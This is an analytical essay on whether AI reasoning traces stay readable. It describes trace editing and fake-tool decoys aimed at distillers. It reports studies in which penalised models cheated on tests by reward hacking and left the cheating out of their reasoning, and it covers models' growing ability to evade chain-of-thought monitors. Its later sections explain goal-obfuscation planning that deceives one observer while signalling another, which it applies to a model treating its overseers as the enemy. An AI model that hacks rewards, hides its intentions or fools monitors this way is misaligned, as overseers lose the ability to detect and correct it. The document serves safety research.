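No provider is known to use antidistillation sampling, DOGe, CALA, TARS or Answer-then-Edit on a commercial model, but Anthropic uses a simpler editing method. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of that report, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites any remark of 50 to 500 tokens that an agent makes between tool calls as a shorter paraphrase. When the report came out, Anthropic did this only for Fable 5, whose main reasoning it also summarizes.

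Anthropic tested the two measures together by training other models on real transcripts, with and without the protection. Models trained on the protected transcripts improved clearly less at programming and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

Some customers found out about the paraphrasing by accident. In the forum post *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer explains that text their agent wrote mid-task came back reworded. They eventually found the explanation in the user guide for Amazon's cloud service. According to the post, customers couldn't turn the feature off, and Anthropic's own documentation didn't mention it.

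Anthropic has also written code to spoil the data that copyists collect. *Inside Claude Code* reports that in March 2026 the company accidentally published the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code, and confirmed the leak. In that code, the programmer alex000kim (2026) found a setting that adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a rival would collect false information. The setting could be turned on or off remotely, so we can't tell from the code alone how widely Anthropic used it. This method changes what the model reads, so the fake tools would also appear in the owner's record, but the owner would know which tools were fake.

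### Traces that pass for the original

Unlike a summary, an edited reasoning trace can look complete. Hartman and colleagues want it to, because a copyist who can spot spoiled traces can throw them away. But if copyists can't detect the edits, honest customers can't either.

TARS would be particularly misleading for someone checking on an agent. Suppose the agent wrote "Maybe I should ask before deleting this folder" and then deleted it without asking. That sentence expresses uncertainty, so it would be among the first sentences TARS removed. The customer would read a trace in which the agent never hesitated, and might conclude that it hadn't recognised the risk. An auditor who studied thousands of these traces could report that the model seldom makes plans or doubts itself, only because an editing program had removed the evidence. Auditors therefore need the original traces, or at least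 to know that the ones they have were edited.

Customers have already objected to a related kind of secrecy. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a document about the model's safety, that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the passage. The measures included altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internals without telling the user. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation attempts, by contrast, were visible to users. The system card ruled out switching to a less capable model, although Fortune (2026) describes the hidden measure that way.

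AI researchers protested, and on 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told *Wired* in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A researcher who unknowingly relies on an edited trace has much the same complaint, though this case didn't involve edited traces.

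A company could avoid most of this problem by labelling edited traces. If it edits everyone's traces, the label barely weakens the defence, because a copyist who learns that sentences are missing still doesn't have them. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence that works only while copyists are unaware of it is weak. Labels wouldn't suit the altered answers that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend for suspected copyists, because a label would tip off the suspects.

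## When training teaches a model to leave things out of its reasoning

A company that encrypts or edits a reasoning trace can keep the original for its safety team to read. But if the model never wrote down the part that matters, the safety team can see no more of it than an outsider can. Training can accidentally produce such a model. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

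### How a penalty removes the statement and leaves the behaviour

Reasoning models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The developer has a model attempt a task many times and gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in the high-scoring attempts. The adjustment normally covers everything the model wrote, including its reasoning trace, even if the reward depends only on the result.

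A reward rarely captures exactly what the developer wants. In a programming task, it may depend on whether the code passes a set of tests, and a model can pass by fixing the code or by disabling the tests. Researchers call cheating of the second kind reward hacking. Models often describe the cheating in their reasoning traces, where a monitor can find it, so a developer might naturally try to stop it by penalizing the model for describing it.

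Suppose a model earns one point for passing the tests, honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer then subtracts a point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning trace.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the code | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
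| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

The penalty gives the model an incentive to keep quiet about cheating that it didn't have before, because silent cheating now scores highest. If silent cheating is rare at first, the model may start by fixing the code more often, since that now scores better than cheating openly. The developer sees less cheating and less talk of cheating, and concludes that the penalty works. But eventually the model cheats in an attempt where it happens to describe its plan vaguely or not at all. That attempt gets the full point, so training makes similar attempts more likely.

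A model can learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning trace without knowing that anyone reads the trace or wanting to deceive them. The penalty depends on what the monitor finds there, so cheating without mentioning it draws no more penalty than an honest attempt.

Training can teach a model to leave a cheat out of its reasoning only if the model can carry out the cheat without writing down its plan. Switching off a test takes very little thought, but a complicated deception might be too hard to work out without writing anything down.

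### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave the first clear demonstration of this effect. The researchers trained a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The model was given a partly finished program and told to make all the tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as editing files. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, served as the monitor with a simple prompt.

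During normal training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments. Each time, the rate of cheating rose sharply until staff noticed and fixed the bug. The agent often wrote explicitly about what it was doing, with remarks such as "Let's hack" in its trace.

The researchers then compared an agent trained as before with one that got a lower reward whenever its trace triggered the monitor. The penalised agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating.

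Two of the traces show the difference. The unpenalised agent wrote that it could skip all the tests by defining a function that always skips, and then added that function. The penalised agent began with "Nothing problematic here", went through several possible causes of the error, and ended by considering whether to fix the program or adapt the test. It then replaced the test's only check with a line that does nothing, so the test would always pass.

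OpenAI let the monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, to study the effect of penalising it in isolation. Anyone who looked at the code would have seen the missing check. Omissions from the reasoning matter more when the actions are hard to judge. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, where a careless remark in the reasoning might be the easiest way to find it.

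OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on their models' reasoning. It found that light pressure could make a model more capable and better aligned, but warned that developers would have trouble telling when the model had begun to hide its intentions. Developers can avoid this pressure by having a separate model summarise the reasoning for customers.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and other independent groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The abstract acknowledges that monitoring reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but recommends investing in it alongside other safety methods and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

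Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, puts the opportunity down partly to luck. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and models struggle to leave information out even when someone tells them to. Korbak sees four ways in which this could end:

- Models could drift away from readable English.
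- Developers could train directly on the reasoning.
- Training aimed at something else could change the reasoning indirectly.
- New designs could let models reason in their activations without writing words.

### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that has decided not to train on its models' reasoning can still do so by mistake. Many rewards now come from graders, language models that read an attempt and score it. If an engineer gives a grader the whole transcript instead of just the answer and actions, the reasoning can influence the score.

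OpenAI found in 2026 that this had happened to several of its models. It had built a system to detect the mistake automatically and ran it on past training. In the case of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. It showed an early draft of its account to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

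OpenAI's main evidence was that letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. These scores come from tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues designed in *Monitoring Monitorability* to track whether a model's reasoning still reveals its behaviour. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

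Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders had marked it down each time, this would have involved only about 15 in every million training attempts. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high because of a multiplication error.) The model might have learned to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and its monitorability score wouldn't have changed. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

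A model trained to leave things out of its reasoning might still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because it would need to reason about the steps. Redwood therefore expected monitoring to keep catching most dangerous actions. But the safety team would lose the passing remarks that reveal a model's bad motives before it acts on them.

OpenAI's comparison of graders was also too coarse to be conclusive. Redwood points out that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% change caused by a grader seeing the reasoning. Over a long enough training run, even a 1% change might alter what a model writes.

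How long is long enough depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential for commercial reasons. Redwood thinks it plausible that even a tiny fraction of that training exceeded all the training in almost any published study of this effect. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, all but one of which exposed more attempts to grading than any released model had gone through. It found no substantial change in the features of the reasoning it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those features, but pointed out that rare admissions of bad motives might disappear at a different rate.

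OpenAI withheld the amount of training because of its competitors, but that also stopped Redwood, a sympathetic outside reviewer, from checking its conclusion. Redwood says OpenAI's account looks very reasonable to a reader who gives the company the benefit of the doubt on what it left out. It wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing only favourable evidence. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which is a good argument for showing drafts to outsiders.

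Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A miscommunication had also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, and an earlier error had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts, most of them near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after that earlier error.

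Anthropic's 8% is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but the damage was not necessarily five times as great, because it also depends on how the grader used the reasoning. Punishing certain admissions could do a lot of harm in a few attempts, whereas even frequent exposure does no harm if the grader ignores the reasoning.

### Google's silent hacks

Google reported a much clearer effect in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally covered the model's reasoning. They gave it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

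Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

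If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while the open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A safety team that counted hacking words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning no longer influenced the reward. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. It is less clear whether the penalty contributed to the rise in hacking, since models often discover more hacks as training goes on.

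A penalty could slow the growth of hacking without stopping it, which would reconcile Google's result with OpenAI's 2025 experiment, in which the penalised agent cheated less. OpenAI compared that agent with an unpenalised one, while Google compared the same model before and after training.

Google's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2026 report of no measurable damage. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's training put much less pressure on the reasoning. Google's model lost points for what it wrote in its reasoning, whereas the reasoning shown to OpenAI's graders seems to have had little effect on their scores. The companies also measured different things. Google counted mentions of the behaviour it had penalised, while OpenAI relied mainly on general scores, which could stay level even if the model stopped mentioning one subject in its reasoning.

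Google's run is therefore better evidence of what happens when a penalty falls directly on the reasoning, while OpenAI's evidence is reassuring about brief, incidental exposure. A company that makes this mistake again should search its model's reasoning for the admissions the grader might have punished, as Google did, and compare the results with a clean run.

### Pressure that spreads from answers to reasoning

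Training may teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning even when, as a precaution, graders see only its answers and actions. Redwood notes that researchers have seen reinforcement learning on outputs affect the reasoning too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper, is about this effect.

A model that learns never to mention a subject in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Similarly, a person who trains themselves not to swear in front of customers may swear less at home.

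The reward can also affect the reasoning directly. Suppose a grader penalises answers containing instructions for making a weapon. A model that has written the instructions in its reasoning is more likely to repeat them in its answer, so attempts whose reasoning omits them earn higher rewards on average. Training then makes the model more likely to leave the instructions out of its reasoning, even though no grader has ever read that reasoning.

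Developers could block the second route by applying the penalty only to the words of the answer, so that it doesn't adjust how the model reasons. This wouldn't stop habits from spreading through the shared weights. To prevent that, developers could have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, and penalise only the one that writes the answer. Running two models is more complicated and probably more expensive, and the answering model might not follow the reasoning it receives.

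A model might also inherit omissions from an older model whose training went wrong, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from earlier ones. Developers who checked the new model's graders might then find nothing wrong, because the problem began in a model they no longer used. Redwood thinks that this inheritance and the spread from answers to reasoning could each plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small accident. It warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on preventing direct training on the reasoning.

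### Training a model to guard its reasoning

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and this may also affect what the models write in that reasoning. If a model is penalized whenever its reasoning appears in an answer, attempts with short or vague reasoning may score slightly better because they contain less that could leak.

A model might instead learn to separate its private reasoning from its public answers, and perhaps write more freely in private as a result. In that case, training against extraction would not harm the safety team.

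The evidence from OpenAI's newest models is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which reviews the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that OpenAI strengthened these models' protections against distillation. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The two changes arrived together, but so did many others, including greater general ability.

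The decline also began before the stronger protections were added in November. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September with much weaker protection against extraction. In one test, telling the model about a monitor could be enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Because OpenAI had already measured the decline in September, the November protections can't explain it, though they might have made it worse.

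According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI's explanation is that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company says was unintentional. OpenAI disputes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a new technique for improving performance might have made Astra's thoughts less transparent.

OpenAI could test whether training against extraction makes a model's reasoning less candid by running the same monitorability tests just before and just after that stage of training. It could also train a second copy on an equal number of unrelated refusals, to check that any change came from learning to guard the reasoning rather than from learning to refuse. OpenAI has the models and the tests, and an outside auditor could do the comparison if the company supplied both versions with their raw reasoning.

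### Why models struggled to hide things on purpose

The most reassuring evidence is about whether models can choose to leave something out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. The researchers took problems from five established benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and programming tasks, and added an instruction to each, such as avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, writing only in lower case or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI calls the resulting set of over 13,000 tasks CoT-Control.

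All thirteen models tested usually failed to follow instructions about their reasoning. The share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, depending on the model. The models often understood the instruction and noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but continued anyway. According to The Decoder, stronger models were also more likely to mention the instruction in their reasoning when told not to, which a monitor could easily spot.

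A model that can't avoid a word when asked will probably have trouble hiding a plan from a monitor. The researchers also tried to make such instructions easier to follow. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts also raised them, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

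Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the effect levelled off. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it. The control score of OLMo, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics.

OpenAI points out that whether a model follows a user's instruction is only a proxy for whether it could hide bad aims of its own. Some features of reasoning are also easier to control than others, so different instructions might have produced higher or lower scores. The Decoder adds that the study didn't test whether further training could teach models to do better.

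The study also can't rule out the kind of damage Google saw. CoT-Control measures how well a model can change its reasoning when someone asks it to. Training had changed the weights of the penalised agent of 2025 so that it tended to write less about its cheating, without any instruction to hide it. This requires no deliberate control. OpenAI similarly warns that direct pressure on the reasoning could still make models harder to monitor even if their control stays low.

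### Evidence that this protection is weakening

The low scores may not have been typical of the industry. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, more than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Gemini models generally, including weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's.

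OpenAI has since become less optimistic too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined models' ability to control their reasoning and their ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, both of which could make monitoring harder. The researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase control. Models that predict text better after their initial training, and models with certain changes to their architecture, are better at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls both abilities imperfect measures of the problem.

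This partly reverses the earlier finding about reinforcement learning. OLMo's score fell in a small model trained only on mathematics, with no reward for following instructions about style. Training on a broader mix of tasks may well teach a model to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning. In any case, developers can't count on ordinary reinforcement learning to keep a model's control over its reasoning low.

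The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had got no further than problems that would take about six minutes.

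A good student could do a lot of simple cheating in six minutes, and much more in 40. The penalised agent of 2025 could switch off a test without writing a plan because the trick was so easy. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, they will be able to carry out harder tricks this way, and a badly designed penalty could teach them to leave those out of their written reasoning too.

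Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the institute told them to. They still had difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only with explicit instructions, so its results don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

For now, long reasoning is probably the hardest kind for a model to censor, whether it does so deliberately or from a habit learned in training. A safety team can trust the trace of an agent that has worked on a difficult problem for hours more than a few lines written before a quick edit. For short tasks, the team needs to check the model's actions. Mills reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

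## Plans that an ally can read and an enemy cannot

When a system's written reasoning is missing or unreliable, an observer can still watch what it does and try to infer its goal. Researchers in robotics and automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have studied how to make this inference easier or harder. Behaviour is legible if an observer can easily infer the goal from it. Goal obfuscation means acting in a way that stays consistent with several goals.

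In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) demonstrated both kinds of plan with a robot that added sugar to a cup while a person watched. To make its goal legible, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar, then poured it. To hide its goal, perhaps to protect a secret recipe, the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir, then poured sugar from an unlabelled container, so the person couldn't tell whether it was sugar or salt.

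Sometimes a friend and a rival watch the same actions. A soccer player, for example, may use a feint that fools an opponent and signals to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) formalizes this as a planning problem in which one agent must inform an ally and keep an enemy uncertain.

### The truck and the four packages

The full version of the paper (2019) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B each have two packages, so there are six possible pairs, and each pair is a candidate goal. The ally and the enemy both know what the factories have in stock, but not which pair the truck will deliver. The ally has a database of barcodes that shows which factory a loaded package came from, but not which package it is. The enemy can't tell any of the packages apart.

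If the truck loads one package from each factory, the ally is left with four possible pairs. If it loads both packages from factory A, only one pair fits, so the ally knows the goal. Either way, the enemy sees the truck load two packages and can't rule out any of the six pairs.

This works so well partly because the truck can choose which packages to deliver. If it had to collect one package from each factory, the ally could not have narrowed the goal down to fewer than four pairs.

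### Counting the goals that remain

Each observer has a sensor model, a rule that determines what it perceives when the agent acts. Several actions can produce the same signal, just as all four packages look the same to the enemy. Each observer also has a belief, the set of situations that fit everything it has perceived so far. After each action, the observer works out what could have happened in each of those situations and keeps only the results that match the new signal.

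At the end of the plan, let *X* be the number of candidate goals that the enemy still considers possible, and *C* the number that the ally does. If there were *n* candidates to begin with, the plan's goal difference is

GD = (*X* − *C*) / (*n* − 1).

A score of 1 means the ally knows the goal and the enemy has ruled nothing out. Loading both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, while loading one from each factory scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. A negative score means the enemy has narrowed the goal down further than the ally has.

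The planner can also set limits, such as leaving the enemy with at least *k* possible goals and the ally with at most *j*. If all the goals were equally likely at the start and both observers reason perfectly, the enemy has at most a 1/*k* chance of identifying the true goal, and the ally has at least a 1/*j* chance. With *k* = 4 and *j* = 1, the ally is certain of the goal, while the enemy is right at most a quarter of the time.

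### Why the ally needs an advantage

Suppose the ally and the enemy start with the same belief and have the same sensor model. Each of the agent's actions then sends both of them the same signal, so they rule out the same situations and continue to share the same belief. At the end of any plan, *X* equals *C* and the goal difference is zero, so no plan can leave four goals possible for the enemy and only one for the ally.

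Kulkarni and colleagues mention in a footnote that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensor model. Strictly, the observers must also start with the same beliefs, because an ally who knows something in advance can draw a different conclusion from the same signal.

A positive score also requires the ally to see or know something that the enemy doesn't. Suppose the enemy starts out knowing everything the ally knows, and can tell apart any two actions that the ally can. Then the enemy can rule out every situation that the ally can. This stays true after every action, so *X* can never be larger than *C*.

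That advantage could be better equipment or a private agreement. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that an agent could use semaphore actions, gestures that mean more to its allies than to its enemies. The agreed meanings work like a cipher key, since everyone can see the gesture but only the allies can read it. Anthropic has an actual key to Claude's encrypted reasoning. An outside auditor with only an ordinary customer account and no more knowledge than other customers has no such advantage. Anything that hides a model's goal from those customers also hides it from the auditor.

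The proof treats both observers as perfect reasoners. Real observers differ in skill and computing power, so an ally might infer more than an enemy from the same evidence. But a developer would be unwise to rely on this if the enemy is a well-funded state.

The ally's signals also have to stay private. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, a robot moves around a grid. The enemy can tell only whether each move is vertical or horizontal, while the ally can tell only whether it is towards the north or east, or towards the south or west. Neither can identify a move alone, but anyone with both signals can. For example, a vertical move towards the north or east must be north. An enemy who intercepted the ally's signals could therefore identify every move.

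### How well the planners separated the observers

Kulkarni and colleagues tested two planners on six standard types of problem, with 30 random problems of each type. One planner used integer programming, an optimisation method, to find the largest goal difference possible in a given number of steps. The other searched for any plan that met the limits *k* and *j*.

Integer programming achieved the largest goal differences on the three simpler types, but it was slower than the search planner and produced longer plans. An ordinary planner that ignored both observers was fastest and did worst at keeping the enemy less informed than the ally. Integer programming couldn't handle the three harder types, so only the search planner has results for those.

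| Type of problem | Average goal difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Logistics (deliveries) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Driverlog (deliveries with drivers) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Each of these problems had five candidate goals, so a score of 0.25 means that the enemy had one more candidate goal left than the ally. The gap is small given that the ally had a better view. In Blocksworld, for example, the enemy saw only that the robot had stacked a block, while the ally could also narrow down which block it was.

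The planner might have done better with stricter limits. Kulkarni and colleagues required plans to leave the enemy with at least three possible goals and the ally with at most three, so a plan could leave both with three. The planner also hit the 20-minute time limit on seven of the 90 harder problems. Still, it never left the enemy better informed than the ally, as older methods designed for a single observer sometimes did.

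### What hiding costs

Hiding a goal often takes extra steps. In their 2018 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with four blocks stacked in the order B, C, A, D from top to bottom. The robot has to put A on B, which takes at least six steps. The observer can tell a lift from a drop but can't see which blocks the robot is handling. To keep three goals possible from the observer's viewpoint, the planner used twelve steps. The robot finished its real task in the first six and spent the rest moving C and D.

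Kulkarni and colleagues call such steps "time-wasting" actions. They make obfuscated plans longer on average than legible ones:

| Type of problem | Obfuscated plan | Legible plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9.33 steps | 6.9 steps | 35% |
| Storage | 7.83 steps | 5.27 steps | 49% |
| Gripper | 6.88 steps | 6.75 steps | 2% |

The comparison is rough, because three of the 15 Blocksworld problems and one of the ten Gripper problems had no legible solution. It also doesn't show how much longer hidden plans are than the shortest possible ones, since legible plans can themselves be longer than necessary. In the example with four blocks, the legible plan took eight steps. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gives another example, in which a rescue robot takes a less efficient route, crossing obstacles to avoid seeming to head for the wrong destination.

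With two observers, the agent may have to be less clear to the ally to confuse the enemy. Finding a plan can also take a lot of computation. Even with one observer, the memory needed to determine whether a suitable plan exists can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Private plans and secure plans

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) proposed common definitions for words such as "legible", "transparent" and "private", which researchers had used inconsistently.

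| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Explicability | The behaviour is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects |
| Predictability | An observer who knows the goal can tell how the agent will reach it |
| Legibility, or transparency | The behaviour leaves few goals possible |
| Goal obfuscation, or privacy | The behaviour leaves many goals possible |
| Plan obfuscation | An observer who knows the goal can't tell how the agent will reach it |
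| Security | The behaviour leaves many goals possible and would look the same whichever of them was real |

Deception is a form of obfuscation that can also make a false goal look more likely than the real one. "Transparency" here means only what an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal, which is much narrower than its meaning in debates about AI companies.

The difference between privacy and security matters if the enemy has a copy of the planner. Suppose a truck could be heading for either of two warehouses, and both the north road and the south road lead to both, so either route is private. But if the planner always picks the north road for one warehouse and the south road for the other, an enemy can run its copy with each goal and see which goal produces the route the truck took. A secure planner would give the same route for both warehouses.

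A plan that is private but not secure therefore depends on keeping the planner secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle advises against. Kulkarni and colleagues' 2018 method has this weakness because it assumes the observer has no access to the planning process. If the observer does have access, they suggest adding random noise to the planner's choices. The search planner for two observers adapts the same method, so its guarantee that the enemy has at most a 1/*k* chance of identifying the goal probably depends on the same assumption. In *Obfuscatory Behavior and Deceptive Communication* (2022), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati argue that the process of limiting leaks must itself be secure.

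### Enemies who know more or do more

All the work that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed assumed a passive observer, and the work on making behaviour understandable looked only at single encounters. Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the eavesdropper full knowledge of the mathematical model in which the agent makes its decisions, which is closer to what Kerckhoffs would recommend. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers an enemy who can interfere with the agent's surroundings as well as watch.

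An enemy who suspects a trick is harder to model. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that its approach to hiding a goal assumes the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to deceive her. Dropping that assumption would usually require game theory, because each side would have to anticipate the other's reasoning.

The closest successor to the two-observer problem is about robots moving through a space in which each observer can see only certain areas. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, score a path by how confident an observer would be of the true goal, giving more weight to the early part of the path:

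legibility = ∫ *P*(*t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

Here *T* is the length of the journey and *P*(*t*) is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal at time *t*. The observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently, so a goal seems more likely if the path so far would be a good way to reach it. An observer with a limited view judges only by the part of the path it can see.

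The planner aims for a high score with the ally and a low one with the enemy, and a weight sets how much each observer matters. Yammanuru and colleagues compared its paths with a straight line to the goal:

| What the observers see | Path | Ally's score | Enemy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Planned | 0.540 | 0 |
| Enemy sees everything the ally sees | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
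| | Planned | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Ally sees everything the enemy sees | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Planned | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views only partly overlapped, the robot could pass through the ally's area and go around the enemy's. The enemy's score of zero slightly overstates this success, because any observer who never sees the robot is scored zero, even though it could still guess.

When the enemy could see everything the ally saw, the robot couldn't confuse one without confusing the other, and both scores fell by about 0.04. Giving the ally a wider view makes it possible to mislead only the enemy, but doesn't guarantee it. In a test where the ally had the wider view and the enemy's weight was four times the ally's, the planner moved the robot towards a false goal, which misled both observers, and both scores fell again.

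Yammanuru and colleagues leave open what happens when observers share information or learn from experience. An enemy who sees the same feint several times may learn to recognise it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies an observer that learns.

### A planner that serves someone else

In the two-observer problem, the planner is on the ally's side, but the mathematics works equally well if the "ally" is a criminal and the "enemy" is a safety team. Chakraborti and colleagues call the ability to predict how an observer will interpret behaviour dual-use, because an agent can use it to reveal its intentions or to hide them. *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* (2024) uses the same optimisation problem for both purposes. The agent maximises a quantity to hide a secret as well as possible, or minimises it to reveal the secret as clearly as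 possible, and in either case must still complete its task with a given probability.

A misaligned model might therefore treat its overseers as the enemy. By the argument about views, an overseer who sees and knows at least as much as the model's accomplice, and reasons equally well, can learn at least as much from the model's actions. This gives the overseer some protection, but the model could still hide its goal from both of them.

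A large neural network also differs from these planners in having no explicit goal. The truck's planner starts with the true goal and a list of alternatives, but a language model's developers have to infer its underlying aims from its actions, its internal states and a reasoning trace that may be incomplete. Without a list of candidate goals, they can't count how many remain possible for each observer, so they can't set *k* or *j*.

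Training can replace part of the planning. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* describes agents trained to reveal or hide their intentions without a model of the observer. The training adjusts how much information an agent's actions carry about its goal, but researchers still need to know the goal to measure that information.

Kulkarni and colleagues' planner also needs an exact description of what each observer can perceive. If the truck's enemy had secretly obtained the barcode database, loading both packages from factory A would reveal the goal to the enemy as well as the ally. The goal difference would fall from 1 to 0, but the planner would still calculate it as 1.

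## What outside auditors are allowed to see

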